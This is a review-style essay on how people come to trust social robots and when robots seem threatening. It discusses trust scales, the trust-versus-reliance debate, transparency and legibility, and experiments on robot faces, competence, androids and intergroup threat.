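# Trust in social robots and whether understanding their intentions makes them less threatening

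## What trust and threat mean in meetings with robots

Social robots are physical machines built to interact with people in homes, hospitals, schools, shops and streets. Suppose a wheeled robot about the height of a child is delivering medicines on a hospital ward, and it rolls down the corridor towards a patient who is out walking. She cannot tell whether it will come to her, pass her or turn into a side room. She may be fairly sure that it will not hit her but still want it to keep its distance. If the robot used a light or speech to show her where it was going, she might trust it more, or feel less threatened by it, or both, or neither. Experiments on this question are hard to compare, partly because researchers use "trust", "threat" and "transparency" to mean several different things.

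Social robots vary in form and use. Pepper, from SoftBank Robotics, is a humanoid on wheels that has greeted customers in shops. ElliQ, from Intuition Robotics, sits on a table and talks with older people. PARO is a robotic baby seal that responds to touch and voice, and care homes use it with residents who have dementia. A character on a screen does not count, since it has no body that could move towards anyone. Household appliances are harder to classify. Sweeney (2022), in *Trusting social robots*, includes the Roomba vacuum cleaner because some owners name it and talk to it, although its makers never designed it for company. If a social robot must be designed for social use, the Roomba is an appliance that people happen to treat socially.

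Social robots are often less autonomous than they look. In many experiments, a hidden operator controls the robot and speaks through it, a setup researchers call a Wizard of Oz study. Participants who guess at the robot's intentions may then be guessing at the operator's.

### Performance trust and moral trust

Trusting a robot means being willing to be vulnerable to it because one expects it to act well. The idea comes from a 1995 definition by Roger Mayer and colleagues, who were writing about people in organisations. Most studies of trust in robots now start from that definition, according to Hannibal's *The Trust-Vulnerability Relation* (2022). A patient who expects a robot to stop but still flattens herself against the wall does not yet trust it in this sense, because she is unwilling to make herself vulnerable to it.

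Her expectations can be of two kinds. Performance trust is the belief that the robot is capable and reliable, such as that it will brake in time and bring the right tablets. Moral trust is the belief that it is sincere, ethical and well disposed towards people, and so is not, for example, filming her for marketing. *A Review on Trust in Human-Robot Interaction* (2021) makes much the same distinction, and gives the example of a critical factory job with no human contact, where performance trust alone is enough.

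Research on trust in automation focused almost entirely on performance, and research on robots did the same. In *The effect of social-cognitive recovery strategies on likability, capability and trust*, Cameron, de Saille and colleagues (2021) contrast this with psychological research on how people judge one another, which links trust mainly to warmth and perceived intent. They warn that researchers and participants may not mean the same thing by "trust". For example, an experimenter may be trying to measure confidence in a robot's brakes while the participant is rating its character.

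The Multi-Dimensional Measure of Trust (*MDMT*; Ullman and Malle, 2019) measures trust in a robot's performance separately from trust in its morality. People rate a robot from 0 to 7 on sixteen descriptions. Eight concern performance, such as "reliable", "predictable" and "competent", and eight concern morality, such as "sincere", "candid" and "principled". Each item also has a "Does Not Fit" box for descriptions that don't apply to the robot. Ullman and Malle's *Measuring Gains and Losses in Human-Robot Trust* offers a study of 798 people in 32 conditions as evidence that these components of trust can vary separately.

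A later version has twenty items and adds benevolence, the sense that the robot looks out for others. Its documentation is thin. HRI Scale Database's *Multidimensional Measure of Trust* (2024) gives the published paper 3 of the 13 points on a checklist for building a scale, and notes that much of the missing detail is in Ullman's dissertation.

The scale also complicates tests of whether clear intentions raise trust, because it counts openness as part of trust. "Predictable" is one of the performance items, "candid" is one of the moral items, and the later version has a group of items for transparency. A robot that announces its next move may therefore score higher on trust just for being open.

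Some researchers instead look at behaviour, such as whether people follow a robot's directions, but people can do so for reasons other than trust. *Conventions and research challenges in considering trust with socially assistive robots*, a review of work with older adults, cites an experiment whose participants obeyed a robot partly because they were enthusiastic about taking part in science.

### Trust or mere reliance

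Some philosophers and sociologists think "trust" is the wrong word for how people relate to robots. They often use the example of someone who relies on a ladder while cleaning the gutters. If the ladder gives way, he may be hurt and angry, but feeling betrayed would make no sense, because the ladder made no commitment to him. On this view, trust differs from reliance partly because people who trust are ready to feel betrayed.

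Wacquez, Zibetti and colleagues (2025), in *What Can Robots Teach Us About Trust and Reliance?*, spell the objection out as four conditions that trust between people meets and dealings with robots do not:

- Both parties commit themselves to the relationship.
- The trusted party could betray the other for its own gain.
- The person who trusts submits to the other's judgement and stops checking.
- Each can make claims about how the other ought to behave.

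A robot can disappoint people, through a fault or because they overestimated it, but it has no interests to pursue at their expense. It also makes no sense to demand that a robot treat people as they deserve. Wacquez and colleagues write that a sociologist could conclude that roboticists have been studying something other than trust. They also quote the opposing view, that trust can be one-way and a person can trust a robot that has no intentions of its own. They look for a middle way in a broader idea of trust as a practical, largely unreflective way of engaging with a situation. People have expectations of robots, and often react to a breach much as they would with a person.

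Sweeney accepts that people adopt an attitude of trust towards robots and asks whether they are right to. Part of the evidence comes from a long-term study in which people over fifty lived with a rabbit-shaped robot. One participant apologised to it for being busy, several missed it afterwards, and one reported trusting it only when it believed them. These remarks show how people talk about a robot they are used to, but they are weaker evidence that anyone accepted a real risk because of it.

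The argument starts with the claim that people trust social robots because the robots behave in the friendly, attentive ways that lead people to trust each other. Among humans, this behaviour is decent evidence of a cooperative attitude, since most people's manner roughly matches what they think and want, but a robot has no attitude behind its behaviour. So if people trust a robot because they take its friendliness as evidence of a cooperative attitude, they are making a mistake.

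Sweeney denies that they take it that way. Under Sweeney's theory of fictional dualism, a social robot is a manufactured product to which its user adds a fictional character. An owner who names her PARO Snowy can enjoy Snowy's company and still remember, whenever she chooses, that PARO is a product. But she cannot learn anything about the product from Snowy's manner, because Snowy would be just as affectionate if PARO had started recording private conversations for sale to a marketing company. Trust in Snowy is therefore appropriate only as long as the assumption that the product is reliable holds.

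People can also hide bad intentions, so Sweeney considers whether robots pose any new risk. Sweeney answers that people still trust each other because deception is the exception, whereas a robot's show of feeling never corresponds to anything inside it.

Sweeney considers a PARO that secretly passes on its owner's data unreliable, because it does something beyond its advertised purpose. But selling someone's conversations is something people do through a machine, not a malfunction, so much of what Sweeney calls product reliability looks like moral trust in the company. Wacquez and colleagues make a similar point when they observe that robotics research has almost ignored trust in the institutions that build and deploy robots. For the patient in the corridor, then, whether the robot has good intentions is largely a question about the hospital and the manufacturer. Clear behaviour can't fully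 answer that question, because a robot can make it obvious that it is heading for bed four without revealing what happens to its camera footage.

Hannibal answers the ladder argument differently. In the dissertation, Hannibal concedes that robots lack the mental states and moral reasoning that philosophers usually require of a trusted party. Yet designers give robots speech, gestures and faces, and people respond to them as if they had motives, which they seldom do with ordinary objects such as shelves. Hannibal proposes treating trust as an event, and asking whether a meeting involves a risk of harm, uncertainty about whether the harm will come, and a person who agrees to be exposed to it, rather than whether the robot has the right properties. Hannibal illustrates this with *Rest Energy*, a 1980 performance in which Marina Abramović and Ulay held a drawn bow between them for about four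 minutes, with the arrow pointing at Abramović's heart.

Hannibal ran an interactive online survey to find out whether such events also occur in everyday settings. In the survey, Pepper helped people shop for clothes and then let them down in a small way over money, privacy or openness. People felt vulnerable, and the feeling correlated with their trust ratings, though Hannibal left the direction and strength of the link to later research.

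Using a ladder also involves risk, uncertainty and exposure, but Hannibal's account excludes it by requiring that the other party be an agent or look like one. Sweeney argues that looks are a poor basis for trust. The survey cannot settle whether looking like an agent justifies trust, because it only measures what people feel.

There is less disagreement about the facts about people. Viehoff (2023) remarks that a large majority of participants seem untroubled when researchers ask them to rate how trustworthy an artificial agent is. *Should we Trust Social Robots?* (2025) holds that people can develop something like interpersonal trust in a social robot, even though it can be neither trustworthy nor untrustworthy. It argues that they should not do so for now, because harm could follow and it would be difficult to find anyone responsible. Experimenters can stay out of that argument because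 a trust rating records a participant's attitude, whether or not the robot merits it.

### Threat and its measures

Perceived threat is the sense that a robot could harm a person, people's livelihoods or what people value about being human. The most immediate harm is bodily, because a heavy, moving robot may share a corridor with people. Researchers often refer instead to perceived safety, which is how free from danger, and how comfortable, a person feels near a robot. Hannibal distinguishes physical safety, a long-standing concern with industrial robots, from psychological safety, which depends on whether people find the encounter comfortable and free of stress. Even a robot whose sensors always stop it a metre short of anyone may make people uncomfortable.

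Robot anxiety is nervousness or fear about dealing with a robot. A person who does not expect to be injured can still feel it because they do not know how to answer when the robot speaks.

Other threats do not require the robot to be nearby. Robot researchers distinguish two kinds, borrowing from psychological research on hostility between human groups. Realistic threat is perceived danger to safety, jobs or resources. Identity threat, which a very humanlike robot may provoke, is perceived danger to the distinctiveness or standing of human beings.

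No single instrument covers all of this. A common measure of perceived safety is a short block of items in the Godspeed questionnaire, which dates from 2009. People rate themselves on five-point scales from anxious to relaxed, agitated to calm, and quiescent to surprised. These items all describe the person's state at that moment, so a patient who thinks the robot is dangerous but sees it parked safely behind glass could report being relaxed. The surprise item is a particular problem in studies of intention, because a robot that does something unexpected and charming would shift it too.

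The Negative Attitudes towards Robots Scale consists of fourteen statements about interacting with robots, their influence on society and robots with emotions. It measures attitudes people already hold, so it is better at explaining why two patients react differently to the same robot than at detecting whether a signal light affected either of them. The Robot Anxiety Scale is more closely tied to the encounter, covering worries about whether the robot can follow a conversation, how it will move, what it will do and how to talk to it. It has a similar problem to the trust scale, because someone who has just heard where the robot is going has less to worry about on the items concerning its movements, whatever else they feel about it. To measure realistic and identity threat, researchers usually ask people how much they agree with statements such as that robots will take jobs or that they blur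 the line between people and machines.

Bodily measures avoid the wording problem. Electrodes on the fingers measure skin conductance, which rises as the sweat glands become more active. This indicates arousal, which can come from delight as well as fear. Researchers also record how close people walk to a robot, or how close they let it come before they stop it or step back. Keeping away suggests discomfort, but people have little choice in a narrow corridor, and a curious person may step closer to a robot that makes them nervous.

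Trust and unease can easily occur together. Suppose the patient has been on the ward for a week. She has seen the robot make dozens of rounds without touching anyone, she lets it bring her tablets, and she has no reason to think the hospital is misusing it. She would rate it highly on both performance and morality. Then it comes up behind her at walking pace, and she stiffens, grips the drip stand and moves to the wall. Her opinion of the robot, based on a week of seeing how such encounters turn out, has not changed. She is reacting to something heavy that she cannot see and that has given no sign of detecting her. If she also happens to work as a hospital porter, trusting the robot may even make it more threatening, since the better she thinks it does its rounds, the more reason she has to fear for her job.

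Hannibal's second shopping study focused on a mild breach of privacy by the robot. How vulnerable people had felt was only slightly correlated with whether they would consider dealing with it again, and those who would go back said it was useful or entertaining. Measuring only willingness to return would have missed much of the discomfort. A person may also feel comfortable with a robot without being willing to rely on it, for example by finding PARO soothing to hold but never trusting it to call a nurse.

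### Transparency and the meanings of "legibility"

Transparency is how well people can understand what a robot is doing, why it is doing it and what it will do next. *Measuring transparency in intelligent robots* (Angelopoulos, Lacroix and colleagues, 2025) calls these three parts legibility, explainability and predictability, and presents a questionnaire on transparency called TOROS. In the corridor, the patient would need to understand that the robot is making a delivery, that it has slowed down because of her, and that it will pass on her left.

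Earlier definitions of transparency mostly covered only one part of it. Angelopoulos and colleagues quote one that makes transparency the opposite of unpredictability, another based on whether users understand the robot's ability, intent and constraints, and a third that equates it with the robot offering explanations. The principles of robotics from Britain's Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council add a further meaning. They require that a robot's "machine nature" be transparent, so that designers do not use deception to exploit vulnerable people. A robot could meet that requirement by looking like a machine, without its next move being any easier to predict.

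Understanding a robot is also different from trusting it. Angelopoulos and colleagues treat transparency as separate from trust because it concerns whether people can understand how a system functions, not whether they judge it reliable or benevolent. The patient might understand that the robot is coming to take her blood and like it less for that reason. She might also understand every movement without knowing the robot's stated intent, which is what the hospital or the maker tells people the robot is trying to achieve, and for whose benefit.

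Researchers use "legibility" in at least three senses. Angelopoulos and colleagues use it to mean that people know what the robot is doing. Engineers who design robot movement generally mean that an observer can infer the robot's goal quickly and confidently, well before the robot reaches it. Others call a robot legible when its behaviour meets people's expectations.

Making a robot's goal clear can conflict with moving as people expect. Suppose a robot is heading for the left-hand one of two neighbouring beds. If it takes the shortest path, it does what most people expect, but for much of the way an onlooker cannot tell which bed it is heading for. If it swings out to the left early, the onlooker can tell sooner, though the route looks odd. Two researchers could agree about what happened, yet one could call the curved path more legible and the other less legible. It is clearer to use "legibility"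 for how quickly and surely an observer can tell the goal, and "predictability" for how well the movement matches expectations. Participants may still treat the two as the same in questionnaires because, as Angelopoulos and colleagues suggest, people who understand something may also feel that it is predictable.

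## How people come to trust a social robot

When the patient first meets the ward robot, she can judge it only by how it looks and talks. A week later, she has also watched it make dozens of rounds. Saeki and Ueda divide the process of accepting a robot into three stages (first contact, interaction and decision) and argue that impressions from each stage carry over into the next. Trust probably develops in a similar way. However, Bender, El Faramawy and colleagues (2021) point out in *The role of successful human-robot interaction on trust* that participants in most studies only imagine dealing with a robot or look at pictures and videos of one. Researchers therefore know more about people's initial trust in robots than about their trust after long acquaintance.

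### First impressions

Psychologists who study how people form impressions of strangers hold that judgements of warmth and competence matter most. Warmth is whether the stranger seems to mean well, and competence is whether they seem able to act on their intentions. People judge warmth first, because that is how they work out whether the stranger is a friend or an enemy.

*The Effect of Trust and its Antecedents on Robot Acceptance* (Fischer, Kim and Hong, 2023) examined how impressions of warmth and competence relate to trust in the robot Pepper. The researchers recruited 239 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and showed them a picture and a written description of the robot. Participants rated its warmth and competence, then its ability, benevolence and integrity, which the researchers combined into a trustworthiness score. Participants also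 answered separate questions about trust itself, such as whether they would rely on Pepper without hesitation, and about whether they intended to use it.

The researchers then ran a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of the link between two measures runs through a third. Each extra point of warmth went with 0.55 points more trustworthiness, and each extra point of trustworthiness went with 0.73 points more trust. Multiplying the two gives 0.40, which is the part of the total 0.48 link between warmth and trust that runs through trustworthiness. The remaining 0.08 was too small to distinguish from zero. Competence followed the same pattern, with 0.45 of a total of 0.47 running through trustworthiness. In a longer model, good first impressions were linked to higher trustworthiness, which was linked to more trust, and trust was linked to a stronger intention to use Pepper.

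All of this is correlational. Nobody made Pepper seem warmer to some participants than to others, and everyone answered all the questions in one sitting, so the order of the steps comes from theory. Someone might have rated Pepper as warm because they already liked the idea of owning one. The longer model also assumed that first impressions have no direct link to intended use, so it could not show whether people would use a likeable robot without trusting it. The questions about warmth and competence asked how society views social robots, which can differ from a participant's own first impression of Pepper. *What Makes People Use Social Robots* (2025) reports a similar online study of 236 people, also correlational, in which warmth and competence again predicted trustworthiness. Adding trustworthiness to a standard model of technology acceptance helped to predict who intended to use a robot.

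Experiments that change a robot's face give firmer evidence about what causes trust. People tend to trust adults with babyish faces, and *The Influence of Facial Features on the Perceived Trustworthiness of a Social Robot* (Barrow and Moore, 2025) tested whether the same holds for robots. The study used Furhat, a robot head that projects an animated face onto a translucent mask from inside. Thirty-two people sat opposite it and saw eight faces, which combined large or small eyes, round or narrow eyes, and thick or thin eyebrows. They rated each face on five statements, including one about suspicion of the robot's intent. They also played a trust game in which they chose how many tokens to give the robot. Those tokens would multiply, and the robot could return any number of them. Participants never learned how many it returned, and the rules barred them from asking about its intentions.

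Faces with round eyes scored about 4.3 out of 7 for trustworthiness, compared with 3.7 for faces with narrow eyes, and people also gave them more tokens. Eyebrow width made no clear difference, and eye size did so only in combination with shape. People trusted faces with small round eyes the most and those with small narrow eyes the least. Some participants described the large eyes as "very intense" or "alien in appearance", so the researchers may have enlarged them too much for a fair test.

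Since the same people rated every face, differences between people cannot explain the result. The significance tests are less precise than they look, because they appear to treat the 256 ratings as coming from 256 different people. The stakes were also low, with two £25 vouchers as prizes for the whole group. Still, people trusted the round-eyed robot more even though it was the same machine running the same program, and its eyes gave no clue about what it would do with the tokens. Barrow and Moore did not measure threat, so it is unclear whether rounder eyes also made the robot less unsettling.

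Other features of a robot's looks and manner also affect how people respond to it, though not always how much they trust it. *The Influence of Robot Facial Expression and Inclusion Behavior on Rapport* reports an experiment with older adults in which a robot with a happy expression had an acceptance score of 4.45, compared with 4.12 for one with an unhappy expression. Making a robot more humanlike may reduce trust. Robophilosophy's *The Uncanny Social Robot* summarises an online experiment by Katharina Kühne and colleagues, in which people found the more humanlike robots less trustworthy and more uncanny.

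Listeners also differ in how they respond to a robot's manner. The University of Potsdam's *Did you know that Potsdam robots speak Berlin dialect* (2025) describes another online study by Kühne's group, which used a video of Nao, a small humanoid robot, discussing a Picasso painting in Berlin dialect. People who spoke the dialect tended to trust the robot more. The researchers could not assign people a dialect, so this finding is a correlation.

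A robot can also put people at ease without gaining their trust. *Comfort with Social Robots in the Pre-interaction Phase* reports a field experiment in a retail bank comparing a robot that took the initiative with customers to one that stayed passive. Customers felt more comfortable with the proactive robot, but they did not trust it more or feel more inclined to use it. Comfort is one part of perceived safety, so in this case the robot's first approach affected something close to how threatening it seemed.

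### Reliability, appearance and personal traits

In *A meta-analysis of factors affecting trust in human-robot interaction*, Hancock, Billings and colleagues (2011) pooled results from earlier studies to compare the influences on trust. Of the 29 studies they collected, ten provided usable correlations and eleven provided usable experimental results. The average correlation between a factor and trust was 0.26, so a typical factor accounted for about 7 per cent of the variation in trust. In the experiments, the average manipulation shifted trust by 0.71 standard deviations, equivalent to a correlation of roughly 0.33.

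Hancock and colleagues (2011) found that the robot's characteristics, especially its performance, had the strongest association with trust. The environment had a moderate association, and there was little evidence that characteristics of the person mattered. However, they had few studies, all of which predate robots such as Pepper. *Evolving Trust in Robots*, a 2021 update by Hancock, Kessler and colleagues, identified further influences on trust and kept the same three categories of person, robot and context. The 2011 result on personal characteristics is therefore safer to read as a gap in the evidence than as proof that they don't matter.

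In *Older Adults' Perceptions of Robots with Differing Intelligence in Social Multi-Robot Interactions*, Giorgi, Rajapakse and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of competence directly. Twenty-three people aged 60 to 80 played a word game with two small robots, Nao and Buddy, in a laboratory furnished as a living room. Each player had a minute to think of a city, an animal and an object beginning with a given letter. One robot always gave correct answers, often with rare words, and corrected its partner. The other made deliberate mistakes, such as offering an alien as an animal or "Pucharest" as a city beginning with P, and then admitted them. Nao was the competent robot for half the participants and Buddy for the other half, so a preference for one robot's looks should not have biased the comparison.

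Participants trusted the competent robot more and were more willing to use it. The experiment manipulated competence, but the competent robot differed in two ways, as it was more accurate and also did the correcting. Competence had less effect on how people described the robots, and ratings on qualities such as "reliable", "sincere" and "intelligent" did not differ clearly between the two right after the game. Both robots seemed more sincere than participants had expected robots in general to be. A robot can apparently make mistakes and still seem sincere, which fits the distinction between performance trust and moral trust.

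Participants then chose one of the robots to lead them through a breathing and meditation exercise. Many preferred the robot whose looks appealed to them or the one that made humanlike mistakes, which some took as a sign of intelligence. After the exercise, people who had picked the competent robot rated their choice more highly than people who had picked the other one. Giorgi and colleagues see this as a sign that the effect of competence grew with time. But participants chose their own robot, and both robots led the exercise in the same way, so the gap may only reflect differences between the people who chose each one.

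Getting a word wrong in a game does the player no harm. If a robot were bringing someone medication, its mistakes would probably affect trust more and its charm would probably matter less, but this experiment did not test that.

Personal traits are more clearly linked to willingness to use robots. *How context and design shape human-robot trust and attributions* (Biermann, Brauner and Ziefle, 2020) reports an online survey of 228 people in Germany. People with a better opinion of robots were more willing to use them, with correlations of 0.47 for care and 0.51 for factory production. Willingness also correlated with a general readiness to trust robots (0.35 and 0.42) and, more weakly, with enthusiasm for technology. These correlations are with intended use, so they do not show that the same traits make people trust a particular robot once they have met it.

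### What an interaction changes

Bender and colleagues studied people working physically with Rosy, a robot with two industrial arms on a mobile base that is meant to help older people lift heavy things. Fifteen healthy adults under fifty carried a table between two areas of a laboratory, twelve times with another person and twelve times with Rosy. The person steered and the robot followed. A green light meant all was well, yellow meant the robot was getting close to an obstacle, and red meant it had stopped.

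Eight people completed the task without a failure, and their trust in Rosy averaged 4.16. The other seven, whose trust averaged 3.07, failed at least once, either because they steered too near an obstacle and the robot halted or because they let go before it was ready. Anxiety averaged 2.06 in the first group and 2.21 in the second. If those figures are right, the people who had no failures trusted the robot much more but were barely less anxious. With only fifteen people and a rather inconsistent anxiety scale, though, the researchers could easily have missed a modest difference in anxiety.

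The researchers did not assign participants to succeed or fail, so this is also a correlation. Nervous or sceptical people may have steered worse, and one participant suspected that fear of breaking something had made the job harder. The researchers also did not measure trust in Rosy beforehand, so they could not tell whether success had raised it, failure had lowered it, or the two groups had differed from the start.

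It is also odd to count these events as failures of the robot, because it should stop when a person steers towards a concrete column. People who saw this trusted the robot less, although they might have trusted it more for preventing a crash. They may have been judging how smoothly the work went rather than how safe the robot was.

Participants who felt that the robot Rosy adapted to their needs trusted it more (a correlation of 0.74) and were less anxious (−0.74). One of them felt in control because the robot only did what he told it to. The correlations are among the few findings that connect trust and unease to the same perception, and they suggest that people may relax around a robot that responds to them in ways they can follow. The figures are imprecise because there were so few participants, and calm people may have found the robot easier to work with.

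Bagci, Akay and colleagues (2026), in *‘Human-Robot (Fast) Friendship’ as a Tool to Improve Attitudes Towards Robots*, tested a social form of contact with robots. They adapted a method psychologists use to reduce prejudice between human groups, in which strangers become friendly by telling each other about themselves. They compared this friendship-building contact with mere exposure to a robot and with no contact. The friendship-building contact improved attitudes towards robots, apparently by increasing trust. The comparison between kinds of contact was experimental, but the role of trust is less certain because it was inferred from the same sort of mediation analysis that Fischer and colleagues used.

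In a University of Potsdam press release of 16 November 2026, *Beginn einer wundervollen Freundschaft* ("The start of a wonderful friendship"), Zimmermann (2026) wrote that interaction is decisive for whether people accept robots. Acceptance is a different outcome from trust, as the bank's customers and Hannibal's shoppers show. People's reactions to an imagined robot may also be a poor predictor of their reactions to a real one. In *Imagination vs. Reality*, Wzietek, Siebert and Roesler studied acceptance in both imagined and actual encounters with a robot that serves ice cream.

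One good encounter with a robot may make people more willing to use robots for other purposes. After playing and meditating with the robots, participants in Giorgi and colleagues' experiment were more willing to use robots for other sensitive health purposes. But sixteen of the twenty-three had already met the team's robots in earlier studies, and the experiment had no comparison group that spent the time without a robot.

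To study longer periods, researchers have to rely more on what people say about robots they have lived with, such as the reports from owners who missed the rabbit-shaped robot when it was gone. Repeated contact should help people judge a robot's performance, because each round the ward robot completes without trouble gives the patient another reason to expect the next to go well. She learns much less about whether to trust it morally, since a robot that secretly recorded conversations could do its rounds just as smoothly.

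### Factory work and care

People may judge the same sort of robot differently depending on its job. Biermann and colleagues asked participants about robots in factory production and in care. On a scale from 0 to 5, willingness to use robots averaged 3.53 for production and 2.72 for care. They then assigned each participant to one of the two settings and showed them pictures and descriptions of two robots, one humanlike and one plainly functional.

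People were clearly less willing to have robots in care than in production, but they did not clearly trust care robots less. Neither the setting nor the design had a significant effect on trust by itself. The combination did, though it explained only about 2 per cent of the variation. People trusted the functional robot in the factory most. One explanation for the difference between willingness and trust is that people think care should remain a human activity however well the machines perform. Participants did want humans to stay important in care, and more so than in production.

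The setting had more influence on what people thought of a robot's character. In care, they saw the humanlike robot as far warmer than the functional one (2.02 against 3.48, on a scale from 0 for warmest to 5 for coldest). In production, the gap was much smaller (3.12 against 3.49). *Calm beats cute* reports from earlier research that people working with industrial robots tend to prioritise practical qualities, while pleasantness and a feeling of companionship matter more in care. In the online experiment that *Robophilosophy* summarises, prompting people to think of a social context raised their trust in robots overall but did not make the most humanlike ones less uncanny.

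People can also be willing to use a robot while feeling threatened by it. In the focus groups that Biermann and colleagues held before their survey, participants said production robots could reduce their workload, but they also feared losing their jobs to them. The survey's trust scale partly measures threat, because one of its five items is about whether the system's actions will have a harmful or injurious outcome. Someone who became less afraid of a robot would therefore automatically score higher on trust.

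### Trust in whoever deploys the robot

The arguments of Sweeney and of Wacquez and colleagues suggest that a patient who trusts the ward robot is also trusting the organisations behind it. The manufacturer designs the robot, the hospital decides what it is for and whether to pay for maintenance, and one of them controls its recordings. The patient can see very little of this.

Trust based on experience can go out of date. Suppose the hospital installs new software overnight that lets the robot pass closer to people to save time. The robot looks the same in the morning, and the patient is still confident because she has watched it for a week, but what she saw is no longer a reliable guide to how it will move. She now depends on the hospital to have tested the change and to tell her about it.

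In a workplace, the employer is the one who deploys the robot. bidt's *The interaction between humans and robots* cites a survey of more than 500 people by Leichtmann and colleagues, which found worries that robots would take over the interesting parts of a job, cause job losses or make human work less appreciated. According to bidt, whether employees see a new robot as a change for the better also depends on the company. The worries in the survey are mostly about what managers will do with the robot, so an employee could know exactly where it is heading and why, and still fear that the company bought it to replace her.

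Trust in a robot can depend on more than trust in the organisation behind it. Barrow and Moore's participants trusted some faces more than others, even though the robot, the laboratory and the university stayed the same. A patient may also trust her hospital a great deal and still doubt that its new robot can steer.

Experiments usually keep the deployer constant, so they provide little evidence about how much the deployer affects trust. Bender and colleagues tested their robot on the premises of its maker, KUKA, after briefing participants on the risks. Giorgi and colleagues recruited through a local housing organisation, and most of their participants already knew the team. People who volunteer under these conditions probably trust the organisers to keep them safe, which may raise their trust in any robot they meet there. To separate trust in the robot from trust in its deployer, researchers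 could have the same robot behave the same way for everyone, but tell half the participants that a hospital runs it and the other half that an advertising company does.

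## What makes a robot seem threatening

People can find the same robot threatening for different reasons. A patient may fear that a hospital robot will run into her, a porter may fear that it will take his job, and a visitor may dislike the idea of a machine doing a nurse's work. LSE's *What we feel about robots* describes seven studies in which researchers asked 9,274 people in the UK and the US about robots in fields ranging from industry to education. The researchers identified 149 psychological responses, including threat, anxiety and self-doubt, but also companionship, empathy and humour.

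Researchers have to vary a robot's features to find out which ones make it seem threatening. The main experiments that did this measured threat but not trust, so they can't show whether people also trust a threatening robot less.

### Robots as a rival group

Much of this research starts from intergroup threat theory, which psychologists developed to explain hostility between ethnic, national and other human groups. The theory holds that people turn against an outgroup ("them") when they believe it endangers their ingroup ("us"). Robot researchers took the distinction between realistic and identity threat from it. Psychologists often call identity threat "symbolic threat" and include danger to a group's values in it.

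The theory suggests that a very able robot should raise realistic threat, because highly competent outgroups look like stronger rivals for work and resources. It also suggests that a robot closely resembling a person should raise identity threat, because people like to see their own group as different from others.

To apply the theory, researchers treat humans as the ingroup and robots as the outgroup, and they adapt questionnaires from earlier studies of ethnic and national groups.

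A delivery robot may replace a porter, but unlike a human rival, it does not want the job. The questionnaires do not separate fear of robots from fear of what employers will do with them.

### Size and posture

In *Power-posing robots*, Stein et al. tested whether a robot's posture and size affect how threatening it seems. They showed 204 people pictures of the humanoid robot Nao in either an expansive or a constricted pose, and as tall as either a child or an adult. Posture strongly affected how dominant and competent Nao seemed, but it had no clear effect on how threatening or eerie people found it. Size made no notable difference to any of these ratings.

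The experiment shows that people can see a robot as dominant without seeing it as a threat. But because it used pictures, it provides little evidence about how people would feel if an adult-sized Nao stood between them and the door. To study perceived safety near a moving robot, researchers need to put people in the same room as one.

### Human likeness combined with ability

A humanlike appearance can make people treat a robot better or make them more uncomfortable, depending on the situation. *The Interactive Effects of Robot Anthropomorphism and Robot Ability on Perceived Threat* (Yogeeswaran, Złotowski et al., 2016) cites earlier findings that people vandalise humanlike robots less than machine-like ones. But people feel more embarrassed in front of a humanlike robot during a medical check-up, and they are calmer when rescued by a machine-like robot than by a humanlike one. Yogeeswaran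 and colleagues suspected that human likeness becomes threatening when the robot can also outperform people.

In one study, 311 people in the United States watched a four-minute film, made to look like a documentary, that included an interview with one of two robots. Some participants saw Geminoid HI-2, an android with hair, skin and clothes, designed as a copy of its engineer. Others saw Nao, which has a human shape but is obviously a machine. Both robots had the same recorded voice and looked about the same size on screen. In one version of the film, the robot and the narrator claimed that the new generation of robots could outperform humans at weightlifting, tennis, chess and problem-solving. In the other, they said only that the robots could do these activities.

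Participants then rated how threatening robots in general were, on scales from 1 to 7. The average scores were:

| Robot in the film | Claim about its ability | Realistic threat | Identity threat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Android | Outperforms humans | 4.88 | 4.56 |
| Android | Can do the tasks | 4.33 | 3.87 |
| Nao | Outperforms humans | 4.25 | 3.65 |
| Nao | Can do the tasks | 4.49 | 3.74 |

Only the android that the film claimed could outperform humans stood out as more threatening. Looking like a person did not clearly raise either kind of threat without that claim, and the claim made no clear difference when the robot was Nao. Combining the two had a modest effect, explaining about 2 per cent of the variation in each kind of threat. People who scored high on one kind also tended to score high on the other, with a correlation of 0.65.

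The film also affected support for public spending on robotics research. On a scale from 1 to 10, support averaged 5.94 among participants who saw the android without the claim of superiority and 5.12 among those who saw it with the claim.

People probably did not simply find the android's boasts more believable, because 85 other people in a pilot study thought the two robots about equally capable of the physical and mental tasks. Yogeeswaran and colleagues suggest that a capable robot with an obviously mechanical body may seem like a tool under human control, but they did not test this. They also used only one robot of each type. Nao may look friendlier or less repellent than Geminoid, which could account for some of the difference.

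A robot may seem threatening when it outperforms people at work. Grundke tested this in a laboratory with 104 people and the robot Nao, then repeated the experiment online with 589 people and a simulated AI. People felt their status was threatened when they worked with a machine that could do job-relevant tasks better than humans. So a robot can make people feel outclassed even without humanlike skin and hair, although Grundke measured a threat to status at work rather than to humanity.

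Contrary to expectations, Grundke also found that people who felt more of this threat were more willing to interact with the machine. One possible reason is that the abilities that make a machine a rival also make it useful.

### Looking too much like a person

The best-known idea about humanlike robots is the uncanny valley, which Mori proposed in 1970. This hypothesis holds that people like robots more as they become more humanlike, but recoil when the resemblance is close but imperfect. In *Blurring human–machine distinctions*, Ferrari, Paladino and Jetten (2016) used research on human groups to explain why a close resemblance might also seem harmful. They compare androids to impostors, such as a person who claims to be a vegetarian but eats meat. Group members tend to react harshly to impostors because impostors blur the line between members and outsiders. People could mistake an android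 for a human even though it does not choose to deceive anyone.

In one study, 182 people in Italy saw photographs of a robot and rated four statements about harm from 1 to 7: that the robot seemed to lessen the value of human existence, that it could damage relations between people, that someone could easily use it for evil, and that it would soon control humans. Androids scored 3.23 on average, humanoids with visibly mechanical bodies scored 2.62, and mechanical robots, such as a robotic snake, scored 2.19. The difference between humanoids and mechanical robots could be due to chance.

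In the second study, 51 psychology students, all but two of them women, rated all three types. Androids scored 4.16, humanoids 3.08 and mechanical robots 2.78. The scale's neutral point was 4, so on average participants in the first study disagreed that even androids would do this kind of harm, and those in the second were close to neutral about androids.

The students also rated how far each type of robot blurred the boundary between people and machines. Androids scored 4.47, compared with 2.72 for humanoids and 1.73 for mechanical robots. In a mediation analysis, these ratings accounted for part of the difference in perceived damage. This fits the idea that androids seem harmful because they undermine human distinctiveness, but the measures have two problems.

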